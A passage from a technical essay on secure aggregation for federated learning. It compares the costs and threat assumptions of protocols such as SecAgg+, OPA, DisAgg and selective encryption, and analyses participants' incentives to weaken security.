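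These figures assume that the attacker corrupted its participants before the protocol drew the neighbours. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption for its protocol. An attacker who could see the neighbours first could read a chosen participant's update by bribing or hacking only 24 of them, compared with 600 people if everyone held a share. A server that adds fake participants can also raise the corrupt fraction well above a fifth.

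### A lying server needs fewer helpers

The calculation also assumes that the server reports dropouts truthfully. A server that gives a participant's neighbours conflicting accounts can recover both of the participant's secrets if it collects six shares of each, or twelve in total. Two colluders who release both of their shares and eight honest neighbours who release one each supply these twelve. In the ten-neighbour example, 62% of honest participants have at least two corrupt neighbours.

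When *t* shares restore a secret, a lying server needs 2*t* − *k* colluders among a participant's *k* neighbours. If the threshold is 24 shares out of 40, the server needs eight colluders, which is the average number a participant would have. Signed statements about who took part are one defence, and a higher threshold is another. With a threshold of 32 out of 40, a lying server again needs 24 colluders, but a secret is lost as soon as nine neighbours drop out. At a dropout rate of 10%, this would happen to about 15 participants in every round. Designers therefore need more neighbours per participant, which helps to explain why SecAgg+ uses about 300 against a server that breaks the rules.

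Even then, Ma and colleagues point out that a malicious server in SecAgg+ may learn separate sums for different subsets of participants instead of a single total. With 5,000 participants, of whom 20% are corrupt and 20% drop out, it could obtain two sums. In Flamingo, the server would learn only one sum, covering at least 3,000 participants.

### Savings that assume only an eavesdropper

Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, developed a similar protocol, CCESA, at the same time as SecAgg+. CCESA connects each pair of participants with a fixed probability. The surviving participants have to form one connected network. If they split into two groups with no shared masks between them, the masks cancel within each group, and someone who sees all messages could compute a separate sum for each group.

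The paper reports that CCESA needs only 20 to 30% of the original protocol's resources. This fits its experiment with 1,000 participants, where a connection probability of 0.25 was enough to train an equally accurate model. In smaller groups, the measured savings were more modest. These are the computing times with 10% dropouts and updates of 10,000 numbers:

| Participants | Participant, original → CCESA | Server, original → CCESA | CCESA's time relative to the original |
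|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 → 5.4 s | 9.8 → 8.1 s | About 80% |
| 300 | 21.2 → 10.8 s | 72.8 → 37.1 s | 51% |
| 500 | 35.9 → 15.2 s | 329.6 → 141.5 s | About 43% |

CCESA's privacy proof assumes a much weaker attacker than SecAgg+'s does. Choi and colleagues assume that the server and all participants are trustworthy and that the only attacker is an eavesdropper on their messages. Ordinary encrypted connections already keep out most eavesdroppers. Under this assumption, their privacy formula requires each of 1,000 participants to have only about eight neighbours. Reliability requires about 310, so it determines the number used.

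The tested settings would probably withstand collusion too, although the paper does not prove this. With 500 participants and 10% dropouts, each participant had about 208 neighbours, and reconstructing a secret took 133 shares. If a fifth of participants were corrupt, only about 42 of those neighbours would be. But an operator might rely on the privacy formula alone and choose eight neighbours, which would be dangerous.

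### Committees that finish the sum

Protocols with neighbours still require the server to exchange messages with every participant several times. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) lets each participant send one message per round and leave. A small committee drawn at random from the participants helps the server finish the aggregation, and the operator can replace the committee each round.

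OPA relies on a generator that produces almost the same mask from the sum of several seeds as you get by adding up their separate masks. A toy version multiplies each seed by 37 and keeps the last two digits. If clinics A, B and C choose the seeds 3, 5 and 4, their masks are 11, 85 and 48. They add these masks to their numbers 7, 12 and 5 to hide them, and send the server 18, 97 and 53, which add up to 68 modulo 100.

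Each clinic also splits its seed into shares for the committee. The committee members add up their shares, so the server can recover only the sum of the seeds, 12. Since 12 · 37 = 444, the combined mask is 44, and 68 − 44 gives the correct total of 24. The real generator multiplies the seed by a large public table of numbers and rounds the results, which makes it hard to work back to the seed but adds small errors that the protocol has to correct.

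The committee handles only short seeds, however long the updates are. With 1,000 participants, the server needed 0.31 seconds of computation. Protection makes each participant's upload larger, though. In an example with 20,000 participants, each had to upload 2.36 MB to protect 50,000 numbers, which alone would take 0.2 MB at four bytes each.

OPA's protection against a malicious server requires that corrupt and dropped-out members together make up less than a third of the committee. Suppose 10 of a committee's 60 members are corrupt. A cheating server might request sums for two different lists of participants and subtract one from the other. The 50 honest members answer only once, but the 10 corrupt members can answer both requests, so the server can collect at most 70 answers. If the threshold for each sum is 36 answers, the attack fails because it needs 72. The round can still finish if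 the corrupt members refuse to answer and 14 honest ones disconnect. Setting the threshold this way replaces the signatures that earlier protocols use and removes an exchange of messages.

*Willow*, a related protocol from Google researchers (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), also lets participants send only one message without waiting for one another. According to Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, the size of that message does not depend on how large the committee is, but the committee is fixed and its members must take part in several exchanges. A fixed committee also gives an attacker more time to find and corrupt its members.

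### How DisAgg moves the work

DisAgg goes further and has the committee add up the updates themselves. Participants send it shares of their whole updates, so they need no masks. Mehmood and colleagues compared DisAgg with OPA for 100,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, measuring computing times and estimating transmission times for 5G connections.

| Seconds per round | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
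| Preparation | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Participant's computation | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Participant's communication | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Committee member's computation | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Committee member's communication | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Server's computation | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast overall. Most of the time saved was on the server, which an operator could also speed up by adding processors. But each committee member computed for more than a hundred times as long. The test used server processors for every role, so a phone on the committee would probably take longer than the 19 seconds measured.

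The committee's downloads could be a bigger obstacle. With a million participants and a million parameters, DisAgg's fastest configuration had 1,607 committee members, each of whom would download more than 12 GB per round, compared with 32 MB in OPA. DisAgg can pack more numbers into each share when more members hold shares, so a larger committee could reduce the download to 269 MB and still be three times as fast as OPA. In a test with 10,000 participants and 10,000 parameters, increasing the committee from 220 to 551 members cut the download from 16 to 5.2 MB, but DisAgg's speed advantage over OPA fell from 3 times to 1.18 times.

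Slow connections can cancel DisAgg's speed advantage over OPA. In a test with 100 participants, 10% of them on 3G, DisAgg took longer than OPA if the server waited for everyone. It was faster when the server treated the slow phones as dropouts, but this reduced accuracy by about 1.5% and required a dropout tolerance of 20% instead of 10%. With the higher tolerance, the committee has to be larger to keep the same protection against collusion.

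DisAgg sets the committee size and thresholds so that the chance of too many members being corrupt and the chance of too few staying connected are each below one in a trillion. A committee with too many corrupt members would expose everyone in the round without the server's help, whereas a corrupt set of neighbours in SecAgg+ exposes one participant. In OPA, committee members would have to collude with the server, because they hold only shares of the seeds and the server has the masked updates.

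The protocols make different assumptions about who might attack:

| Protocol | Server | Corrupt participants | Dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg+, with 10,000 participants | May break the rules, except when it collects public keys | 5% | 5% |
| CCESA | Trusted | None | Up to 10% in timing tests |
| OPA | May break the rules | Together with dropouts, under a third of the committee | See left |
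| DisAgg | Honest-but-curious | 10% in the main tests | 10% in the main tests |

SecAgg+ and OPA save work while still protecting against a malicious server, provided the fraction of corrupt parties stays within the stated limit. The original protocol can be configured to withstand larger coalitions. CCESA's proof does not cover collusion. DisAgg is fast but assumes a less adversarial server, and it also relies on the server to choose the committee at random. A server that filled the committee with accomplices could read everything, so Mehmood and colleagues recommend a public source of random numbers for operators who want stronger protection.

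### Separate servers with one owner

Participants who split their updates among several servers upload one share to each, so using fewer servers reduces traffic. Going from three servers to two cuts the upload for a 4 MB update from 12 to 8 MB. If every share is needed to restore an update, this also lowers the collusion threshold, the largest number of colluding servers that still cannot restore it, from two to one.

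A threshold of one protects people only if different parties control the two servers. If one company runs both, an employee with access to both machines, or an intruder with that employee's password, can combine the shares. The same applies if two organisations rent their servers from one cloud provider and someone at the provider can read both.

Putting both servers under one owner avoids the work of involving an outside operator, but it doesn't reduce the protocol's computation or traffic. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe the requirement that most servers not collude as logistically complicated to maintain. It is also hard for participants to check whether the servers have one owner or two, because the messages and the trained model look the same either way.

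### Groups too small to hide anyone

A protocol can withstand a large coalition and still reveal a lot if few people contribute to the sum. After dropouts and colluders, the number of honest updates left is about

(1 − δ − η) · *n*,

where *n* is the number of participants selected, δ the fraction that drops out and η the fraction that is corrupt. If both fractions are 20%, a round with 5,000 participants leaves 3,000 honest updates in the sum, a round with 50 leaves 30 and a round with 10 leaves 6.

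In a group of three, an honest participant has no protection if the other two collude with the server. If a fifth of all participants are corrupt, the chance that both others are corrupt is 0.2², or 4%, which would expose about 32 of 800 honest participants per round. The chance that all the others are corrupt falls to 0.16% in groups of five and to about one in two million in groups of ten. Changing the share threshold cannot lower these probabilities.

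Even if nobody colludes, a sum over three hospitals hides little. In the earlier example of ten hospitals with 32 photographs each, the server could recover only about 30 of the 320 photographs from the sum. With three hospitals, the same attack would probably recover nearly all 96, because it works far better on small batches.

A minimum number of contributors for each entry, like the one Suimon and colleagues set, can prevent sums over very few contributors, provided the minimum is high enough to allow for some of them colluding.

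### What operators disclose

Operators publish more about the size of their rounds than about their thresholds. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of deployments in which a round typically has 50 to 5,000 participants, drawn from 100,000 to 10 million devices. These figures do not include how many shares are needed to restore a secret or how many participants the operator expects to collude. Google has disclosed that it ran the protocol in groups of hundreds of users, but no operator appears to have published its share threshold, so it is unclear whether any has lowered it.

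An operator would gain more from limiting each phone's neighbours when the round is large. At 5,000 participants, switching from the original protocol to one with 70 neighbours per phone would reduce the number of masks each phone generates by nearly 99%. At 50 participants, each phone has only 49 possible neighbours, and generating masks for all of them would take less than a second for a million parameters at the 2017 prototype's speed.

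## Protecting part of the update, reusing secrets and shortening keys

An operator can also protect only part of each update, reuse secrets across several rounds, or shorten the keys, all of which save work without changing the assumed attacker or the collusion threshold. Partial protection has attracted the most research, largely because homomorphic encryption of a whole update takes so long.

### Hiding only the first layer

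*Partially Encrypted Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning* (Sotthiwat, Zhen and colleagues, 2021) splits each update by layer. Ten participants secret-share the gradients of the network's first layer, the layer closest to the original image, and send all other gradients to the server in readable form. Creating the shares took 0.0019 seconds instead of 2.7. Traffic was almost the same as with no protection, whereas sharing the whole update among ten participants makes each of them send about ten times as much. The reductions are so large because the first layer holds very few of the network's parameters, 1,792 of many millions in VGG-16, one of the two networks trained in the study.

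To test whether this was safe, they ran two attacks that search for an image whose update matches the observed one. Both failed to reconstruct a handwritten digit. But the attacks also had to match the secret shares, which are random numbers that no image could produce. A sensible attacker would ignore the first layer and match only the layers it can read.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument, which its authors call "raw". They concede that the server may work out the first layer's outputs, but argue that infinitely many inputs would produce the same outputs if a record has more numbers than the layer has neurons.

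Hospital tables are usually the other way round, with few numbers per patient and many neurons. Take the patient from the earlier example, aged 54, with a blood pressure of 140 and two admissions. Suppose three neurons in the first layer compute age plus admissions, blood pressure plus admissions, and age plus blood pressure. If the second layer is fully connected, the server can divide its gradients as before and obtain these neurons' outputs, 56, 142 and 194. They add up to 392, and half of that, 196, is the sum of the patient's three numbers. Subtracting each output from 196 gives 140, 54 and 2, so hiding the first layer has not protected this patient. If the model predicts the diagnosis, the readable final layer would reveal that too.

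### Choosing the most revealing parameters

*FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) selects individual parameters instead of a layer. Each participant rates every parameter by how strongly its gradient depends on the correct answers in the training data. The server adds up the encrypted ratings without reading them, and participants then encrypt only the highest-rated parameters in each round. The overhead falls almost in proportion to the share of parameters left unencrypted. Jin and colleagues report that it fell by a factor of about 10 for ResNet-50, an image network, and up to 40 for BERT, a language model.

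In their tests, encrypting the top 10% of parameters stopped an attack on a small image network, while 42.5% had to be encrypted when parameters were chosen at random. For BERT, encrypting the top 30% stopped an attack on text. They recommend encrypting the top 30% plus the first and last layers.

*Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *FedML-HE*, tested more attacks and more ways of selecting parameters. The attacker sees an update from a single record, knows the correct label and ignores the encrypted entries. The table gives the smallest share of the update that participants had to encrypt. LAMP uses a language model to search for text, and DAGER applies algebra to the attention layers, which relate words to one another in a language model.

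| Attack and model | Selected by sensitivity | Selected by size of gradient | Selected by size of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search, two small networks | 30% | 20% | No tested share was enough |
| LAMP, BERT | No tested share was enough | 40% | No tested share was enough |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | 60% on one dataset, no tested share on the other | 10% | No tested share was enough |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 0.2–0.5% | 1% | 0.2% |

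An operator who tested only against DAGER could have encrypted the largest 0.2% of weights and considered the text safe, but LAMP would still have recovered it. The sensitivity ratings that had protected BERT in the earlier study also failed here against a different attack. With all of GPT-2's attention layers encrypted, which make up 23% of the update, LAMP still recovered text with a word-overlap score of 0.71 out of 1.

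These thresholds are averages over ten images and a few sentences, and protection varied widely between samples. But they were measured on single-record updates, which are the worst case. Larger batches might require less encryption, which Gu and colleagues leave to future work.

Rating parameters by sensitivity also takes time, about 57 minutes for BERT and 44 for GPT-2 even with a shortcut. Selecting them by gradient size requires no extra computation because participants already have the gradients. But if each participant selects its own entries, the server sees which ones it encrypted, and in a language model's table of words these could reveal someone's vocabulary.

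### Why a failed attack is not a proof

A correctly masked update looks the same to the server whatever the participant's data, so the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided that nobody can break the pseudorandom generator. With partial protection, the readable entries still depend on the data, and they are safe only as long as nobody finds a better way to use them. The server can also store these entries and attack them later if a better method is found.

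Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, reconstructed text from the part of the update for a single BERT component, which holds 0.54% of the model's parameters. Several such components in the middle layers worked almost as well as the complete update. This is strong evidence against hiding some layers and leaving others exposed. It applies less directly to *FedML-HE*, which can select entries to hide in every component.

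Some newer schemes, including *SelectiveShield* (2025) and *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), combine selective encryption with differential privacy. *SelectiveShield* encrypts the sensitive parameters and adds noise to the rest. Noise is also what the existing theory requires. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, describe the evidence for selective encryption as almost entirely empirical. They cite a result for two-layer networks in which the attacker's reconstruction error is at least proportional to

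σ*d* / ((1 − *p*)*m*),

where σ is the amount of noise, *d* the number of values in a record, *p* the hidden share of the update and *m* the number of neurons. Hiding 90% of the update raises this minimum tenfold. Without noise, the minimum is zero however much participants hide.

The guarantee in *FedML-HE* has the same gap. Jin and colleagues prove that full encryption is secure, but their result for partial encryption assumes that noise is added to every unencrypted parameter, and this noise is optional in their software. Even with noise, the bound is weak. They assume that the effect of one person's data on each parameter is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a million parameters and noise of scale 1, encrypting the 30% most affected gives an ε of about 245,000, compared with 500,000 for no encryption. Gboard's models had an ε below 14. A tighter calculation might give a lower ε, but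 the paper does not provide one.

It is unclear how well moderate noise works in practice. Li and colleagues report that their attack still recovered text at a noise level that left the model no better than guessing. This is hard to explain because, at the settings they give, the noise added to a single component would be several hundred times as large as the gradient and should have hidden it.

### Encrypting two digits of every weight

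*PriVeriFL* (Wang, Polato and colleagues, 2024) encrypts part of each weight instead of choosing which weights to encrypt. For example, a participant splits 0.07327445 into 07, which it encrypts with the Paillier scheme, and 0.00327445, which the server can read. For a million weights, the upload fell from 493 MB to about 8 MB, and encryption time on one processor thread fell from 8,318 seconds to 73.

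Nearly all of this saving comes from packing several numbers into each ciphertext, which has room for 2,048 bits. The comparison system puts only one weight in each. Judging by the reported sizes, *PriVeriFL* packs in about 113 two-digit numbers, and its encryption is faster by about the same factor. Encrypting all eight digits of a weight would take roughly 38 bits instead of 18, so 53 weights would fit in each ciphertext. The upload would then be about 9 MB, and encryption would take two and a half minutes. Leaving six of the eight digits readable therefore saves around 1 MB and 80 seconds.

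To decide which digits to protect, Wang and colleagues ran two attacks on finished models. One tested whether a record had been in the training data, and the other reconstructed faces. They deleted digits from the end of each weight and found that both attacks worked as long as the first two digits remained. The first two digits are therefore enough for an attack, but the tests don't show that the other six are harmless, because at most one digit was left in the runs where the attacks failed. A separate calculation over every combination of digits attributed almost all of the model's accuracy to the first two, but it measured only how well the remaining digits classify data on their own.

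A server that knows the starting weights can also use the other six digits to work out small changes to them. Suppose it sends out a weight of 0.07327445 and training changes it to 0.07311445. The server reads 0.00311445, so the new weight could be 0.06311445, 0.07311445 or 0.08311445, among others. If training moved the weight by less than 0.005, the new weight must be 0.07311445, a change of −0.00016.

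In *PriVeriFL* the server creates the initial model, so it knows the starting weights in the first round. If every change is small enough to be contained in the readable digits, the server can work out each participant's new weights, average them and do the same in the next round. Wang and colleagues did not test this attack. The attack would misread any weight that changes more, but small changes are common in training.

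### New masks from an old setup

Participants can safely reuse some secrets. In Flamingo, where a small group of decryptors helps remove the masks, each pair of participants agrees on a lasting secret once. In every round, both feed this secret and the round number into a pseudorandom function to get a new seed and therefore a new mask. Someone without the lasting secret cannot tell the seeds of two rounds from unrelated random numbers.

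Reusing the masks themselves is unsafe. In the earlier example, the pairwise masks added 25 to clinic A's number, 83 to B's and 92 to C's, and each clinic kept only the last two digits of the result. The next table shows two rounds with the same masks.

| | Mask | Round 1 | Round 2 | Second upload minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 7 → 32 | 9 → 34 | 2 |
| B | 83 | 12 → 95 | 11 → 94 | −1 |
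| C | 92 | 5 → 97 | 8 → 00 | −97 → 3 |

The server learns exactly how each clinic's number changed, without any accomplice. If it finds out one of A's numbers, it can calculate A's mask and read all of A's other numbers. A malicious server could arrange this by sending A a model that produces a zero update, as in the attack by Pasquini and colleagues. A would then upload only its mask, 25.

The saving would be small in any case. At the speed of the 2017 prototype, ten hospitals training a model with a million parameters would each need about 0.2 seconds per round to generate masks. A phone in a group of 1,000 would need 18 seconds, but it is rarely grouped with the same phones again.

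If participants reuse the setup, they don't have to exchange keys and shares in every round. But Flamingo's decryptors change over time, so each group must pass shares of a lasting decryption key to the next, and this can fail when phones disconnect. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2024) add a step in *Chu-ko-nu* that redistributes the components of this key. They report aggregation overhead at least 21% lower than that of earlier schemes.

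Long-term secrets make theft more damaging. In Flamingo, the server routinely removes the individual mask of every participant that stays connected, so only the pairwise masks still hide the update. Someone who later steals a phone's long-term key can regenerate its pairwise masks for every round and, with the server's records, could recover all of the phone's past updates. If the phone had used new keys each round and deleted the old ones, the thief could not read any of those updates. Operators can limit the damage by renewing the setup from time to time.

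### Totals from different groups

New masks do not stop a server from comparing the totals of several rounds. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that guarantees for a single round do not extend to attacks across many, because the participants change. Late in training, a participant's model differs little from one round to the next. Suppose the clinics' numbers stay at 7, 12 and 5 while one clinic is absent each time:

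- A and B take part, and the total is 19.
- B and C take part, and the total is 17.
- A and C take part, and the total is 12.

The three totals add up to 48 and count each clinic's number twice, so the three numbers sum to 24. The server, which has followed the rules throughout, can subtract each total from 24 to get 5 for C, 7 for A and 12 for B.

The paper's remedy is to make the selection of participants part of the protocol. For example, if A and B only take part together, no combination of totals can separate A's update from B's. But the server then has to leave out B whenever A is unavailable, and it may have to skip a round if too few participants remain.

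This attack requires at least as many different totals as there are participants to separate. It poses little threat to phones that take part only once, or to hospitals that all take part in every round. A stable group whose members miss some rounds is more exposed, but the server would get estimates rather than exact values because real models keep changing a little.

Zhang, Ekanut and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented Multi-Party Computation Against Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, also hide the total from the server. Participants exchange encrypted seeds and use them to generate the same random numbers. They subtract these numbers before uploading and add them back to the average that the server returns. Because the seeds are new in each round, the server cannot combine totals as it did with the clinics. The seeds are tiny compared with the model. But every participant knows them,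 so any participant who colludes with the server can reveal the true total.

### How little shorter keys save

In the example with 1,000 phones and a million parameters, keys and shares take up 0.22 MB, compared with 4 MB for the masked update. Halving their length from 256 to 128 bits would reduce a phone's traffic by less than 3%. In the example with ten hospitals, each hospital would save about 1 KB. Shorter seeds would not reduce the number of random values participants have to generate.

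The saving is larger when many participants send short updates. With 16,384 participants and updates of a million 16-bit entries, halving the length of the keys and shares would cut traffic by about 24%. But having each participant exchange masks with only 70 neighbours would remove nearly all of the traffic for keys and shares without shortening the keys.

Shortening the usual type of elliptic-curve key from 256 to 128 bits reduces the work needed to break it from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64, which a well-funded attacker can manage. An attacker can also record uploads now and break the keys later.

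A protocol can end up with short seeds by accident. Zhang and colleagues name the standard seed functions of NumPy and PyTorch, two programming libraries, as examples of how to generate their shared random numbers. NumPy's function takes a 32-bit number, which allows only about 4.3 billion seeds. A server could try them all and look for one that produces a list of random numbers correlated with the total it received. A 128-bit seed, used with a generator designed for cryptography, would be 12 bytes longer.

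Key length matters more for homomorphic encryption. With a 2,048-bit Paillier key, each ciphertext is about 4,096 bits long, so without packing, halving the key would halve the 493 MB upload. With packing, the shorter key saves no traffic, because each ciphertext is half as long but holds half as many numbers. Encryption would still become perhaps four times as fast, but Wang and colleagues treat 2,048 bits as the minimum secure length.

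Authentication tags are another exception, since maliciously secure protocols attach one to every number. Shorter tags would save traffic across the whole update but make it easier to guess the key.

### Fewer bits per number

Operators can save more bandwidth by sending less precise numbers, and this does not weaken secrecy. A mask drawn uniformly from the whole range hides an 8-bit entry as completely as a 16-bit one. The range only has to be large enough to hold the sum, so with 1,000 participants, 16-bit entries need 26 bits and 8-bit entries need 18. A masked update with a million entries therefore shrinks from 3.25 to 2.25 MB. Reducing precision further has limited benefit, because even 1-bit entries would need 10 bits.

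If the range is too small, the total comes out wrong. Three clinics that hold 70, 60 and 50 and keep only the last two digits would get 80 instead of 180. This error harms the model, but the server learns nothing more about any clinic.

Packed numbers also need room between them. Suppose one participant packs 25 and 47 into 2547 and another packs 90 and 60 into 9060. The sum is 11607, which reads as 116 and 07, because 47 and 60 add up to 107 and the extra digit carries into the first total. With an extra zero in front of each number, 025047 and 090060 add up to 115107, which correctly reads as 115 and 107.

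BatchCrypt, a system that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, combines lower precision with this kind of packing. It leaves no digits readable, yet it cuts traffic to 1.52% of what ordinary Paillier encryption needs, slightly less than *PriVeriFL*'s 1.65%. It cuts computation to 4.29% of Paillier's, compared with 0.88% for *PriVeriFL*, and lowers accuracy by at most 1%.

Sending only the largest changes is a riskier form of compression, because some entries of the sum may then come from a single person.

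The last table compares these options for 1,000 phones with a million entries each. Its figures are again based on the 2017 prototype's speed of mask generation.

| Version | Traffic per phone | Mask generation per phone |
|---|---|---|
| Everything masked, 16-bit entries | 3.47 MB | 18 s |
| Keys and shares half as long | 3.36 MB | 18 s |
| Only 10% of entries masked | 2.35 MB | 1.8 s |
| 8-bit entries | 2.47 MB | 18 s |
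| 70 neighbours per phone | 3.27 MB | 1.3 s |
| 8-bit entries and 70 neighbours | 2.27 MB | 1.3 s |

Using lower precision and fewer neighbours saves slightly more than masking only a tenth of the update, and it keeps every entry hidden. This assumes that the model can learn from 8-bit updates and that no more than a fifth of the phones are corrupt. An operator who also left 90% of the entries unmasked would save each phone another 1.1 MB and about a second of computation.

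## Do participants have reason to lower the security level?

Beyond the savings that keep every entry of an update hidden, somebody might give up secrecy to save a little more if other people bear most of the harm. The argument that participants will do this has four premises:

1. A participant pays for its protection.
2. It can lower a setting on its own.
3. The other participants cannot easily tell.
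4. Part of the harm falls on them.

A participant in this position weighs the saving against only its own share of the harm, so it lowers the security level further than the group would want.

Economists have studied this problem in other kinds of security. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) describes the security of a connected system as a public good, because what one user spends on it also protects the others. Each user can rely on the others' spending, so the group spends too little. Kunreuther and Heal introduced interdependent security games to study airlines, which have less reason to check their own baggage if a bomb can still arrive in a bag from another airline.

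### Ten hospitals and a saving of 2

Suppose one of ten hospitals can save €2,000 a year by lowering a security setting. A leak would cause €300,000 of damage, and the lower setting raises the yearly chance of a leak by one percentage point, so the expected harm is €3,000 a year. The hospital itself bears €1,000 of this, and the other nine bear €2,000 between them. The hospital lowers the setting because it gains €1,000 a year after its share of the harm, even though the ten hospitals together lose €1,000.

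The others face the same choice. The table gives one hospital's result, compared with a group in which everyone keeps the higher setting.

| | The other nine keep the setting | The other nine lower it |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital keeps it | 0 | −2 |
| This hospital lowers it | +1 | −1 |

Lowering the setting is better by 1 in both columns. If all ten hospitals act on this, each ends up 1 worse off than if none had. They can reach the same result without calculating, by copying whatever has worked better for others, as evolutionary game theory assumes people do, because hospitals that lower the setting always do better than those that keep it.

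A participant lowers a setting if the saving exceeds its own share of the harm, and the group loses if the saving is smaller than the total harm. In the example, the hospital's interest conflicts with the group's for any saving between 1 and 3. If the hospital bore all the harm itself, it would keep the setting, because lowering it would save 2 but cause a harm of 3.

Lowering the security level can save very little computing time. In a group of ten hospitals, generating masks for a million parameters takes a fraction of a second per round, and so does checking for a malicious server. A saving this small would tempt a hospital only if it expected to bear almost none of the harm from weaker security.

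### When one careless member exposes everyone

In the example, each hospital that lowers the setting adds the same amount of harm. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the outcome depends on how individual efforts combine. Protection may depend on everyone's total effort, on the least careful member (the "weakest link") or on the most careful one (the "best shot").

Ten hospitals that search their shared software for flaws would be an example of the total-effort case. Suppose each would lose 10 if an attacker found a flaw first, a unit of effort costs 1, and the chance that an attacker finds one first is e^(−*x*) after *x* units of effort in total. A single hospital has reason to continue only until the chance has fallen to 10%, because further effort would cost it more than it gains. Since all ten benefit from each unit of effort, the best chance for the group is 1%.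 Varian finds that groups of this kind always make too little effort. In his model, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others rely on it. The best-shot case has the same outcome.

Homomorphic encryption with one decryption key for all participants is a weakest-link case, because any participant can expose everyone by leaking the key. Suppose ten hospitals share a key. Each can save 2 by storing it carelessly, but if any hospital does so, all ten suffer an expected harm of 3. If the other nine are careful, a hospital that becomes careless saves 2 and loses 3, so it stays careful. If another hospital is already careless, the key is exposed anyway, and a hospital that stays careful gives up the saving of 2 without preventing any harm. The group can therefore settle into everyone being careful or everyone being careless.

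If the hospitals are alike, what is best for each is also best for the group. Each compares a saving of 2 with a harm of 3, and the group compares 20 with 30. Varian proves that this holds for any number of identical members. But a hospital with outdated computers might save 4 by being careless. It would accept its own loss of 3, and the other nine would lose 27 in total. The member with the least reason to be careful sets the level for everyone, and larger groups are more likely to include such a member. If one hospital in twenty is like this, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a group of a hundred has a more than 99% chance.

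The hospitals can remove this weakness by splitting the key so that six of the ten must cooperate to use it. But each hospital's care then matters less, because one careless hospital changes the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine are careless too. If each has a 20% chance of being careless, this happens 1.7% of the time. Even if exposure would cost the group 100, one hospital's carelessness adds only 1.7 to the expected cost, which is less than the 2 it saves. If all ten are careless for this reason, they save 20 in total but lose 100.

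*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game, in which attackers go after the least protected member. In this game, a hospital that protects its own update badly draws attacks to itself and may spare the others. Because that hospital bears the harm, it has good reason to keep its protection.

### What a participant can change on its own

Participants can lower few MPC settings on their own. The operator or the consortium chooses the protocol, and anyone who skips the demanding part of it makes the sum wrong. In the masking example, clinic A should add 25 to its number 7 and upload 32. If it uploads 7 instead, the masks of B and C no longer cancel, and the total is 99 instead of 24, which is as useless to A as to everyone else.

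Most of the other savings also require the whole group to change. If A masks only a tenth of its entries and B masks all of them, B's masks on the other entries stay in the sum. Participants need keys of the same type and length to agree on a shared secret. The assumed attacker, the share threshold, the number of neighbours and the renewal of long-term secrets are also part of the common protocol. One exception is selective encryption when each participant picks which of its own entries to encrypt, because a participant could pick fewer.

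Secret sharing gives participants more freedom to weaken their own protection. Instead of drawing two random shares, A could set both to 0 and send its actual number as the third. The total would still be right, but the clinic that received the third share could read A's number. This would save A almost no time, since creating the shares took half a millisecond per round in the DDP-SA experiment.

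The table lists what a participant can still do alone in a typical protocol.

| Choice | What it saves | Who bears most of the harm | What others notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using weak random numbers for keys or shares | Almost nothing | The participant | Nothing |
| Storing other participants' shares carelessly | Some security work | The others | Nothing until a leak |
| Releasing shares without checking signatures | A fraction of a second | The partners whose secrets it holds | Nothing |
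| Ignoring differences between model fingerprints | Almost nothing | Mainly the participant | Nothing |
| Leaving after the upload | Waiting and a last message | The operator, and everyone if the round fails | A dropout |

Participants have the most reason to be careless about storage and to release shares without checking, because they save something, nobody notices and the harm falls on others. A phone saves little by leaving early in the original masking protocol, where its last message in a group of 1,000 contains about 32 KB of shares. A committee member in DisAgg has more reason to leave, since it may have to download gigabytes.

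Participants may also skip checks because they expect others to perform them. *SettleFL* (2026) presents a system that pays participants through a blockchain and lets them challenge a dishonest server, which then pays a penalty. For the version that relies on economic incentives, *SettleFL* finds that a participant's only rational deviation is to stay passive and save the cost of checking. If the penalty keeps the server honest, checks find nothing, which gives each participant a reason to stop making them.

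Suppose undetected cheating would cost each hospital ten times as much as running a check, and one check is enough to stop it. A hospital is indifferent about checking when the chance that nobody else checks is one in ten. With two hospitals, this happens when each checks 90% of the time, and both skip the check in 1% of rounds. With ten hospitals, each checks only 23% of the time, and all ten skip the check in about 8% of rounds. Adding hospitals that could check therefore makes the group less safe. Software that checks automatically avoids this problem as long as nobody turns it off.

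### Who pays, who decides and who bears the harm

The owner of a phone hardly notices 18 seconds of computation while the phone is charging overnight, and could not change the protocol without modifying the software. In a group of hospitals, part of the burden is time, and one hospital cannot save time alone because even if it finishes its part early, it has to wait for the slowest member.

Participants' incentive to lower the setting can also disappear when a consortium chooses one setting for everyone. If all ten hospitals in the first example lower the setting together, each saves 2 but loses 1 from its own choice and 2 from the others'. Each hospital would therefore vote to keep the setting. A binding common protocol solves the problem among the hospitals even if none cares about the others.

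Letting the hospitals vote on the setting doesn't solve the problem for patients, who have no vote. Suppose the 2 units of harm that fell on other hospitals fall on patients instead. Each hospital then saves 2 units by lowering the setting and bears 1 unit of harm, so all ten vote to lower it. The outcome then depends on how much of the patients' harm returns to the hospitals as fines, lawsuits or lost trust.

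When the participants are phones, the operator has more reason than they do to lower the security level. The operator bears the burden of recovery after dropouts, chooses the share threshold and the number of neighbours, and need not disclose those choices. A weak setting mostly harms users. The operator may even gain from weaker protection, because secure aggregation hides users' updates from it.

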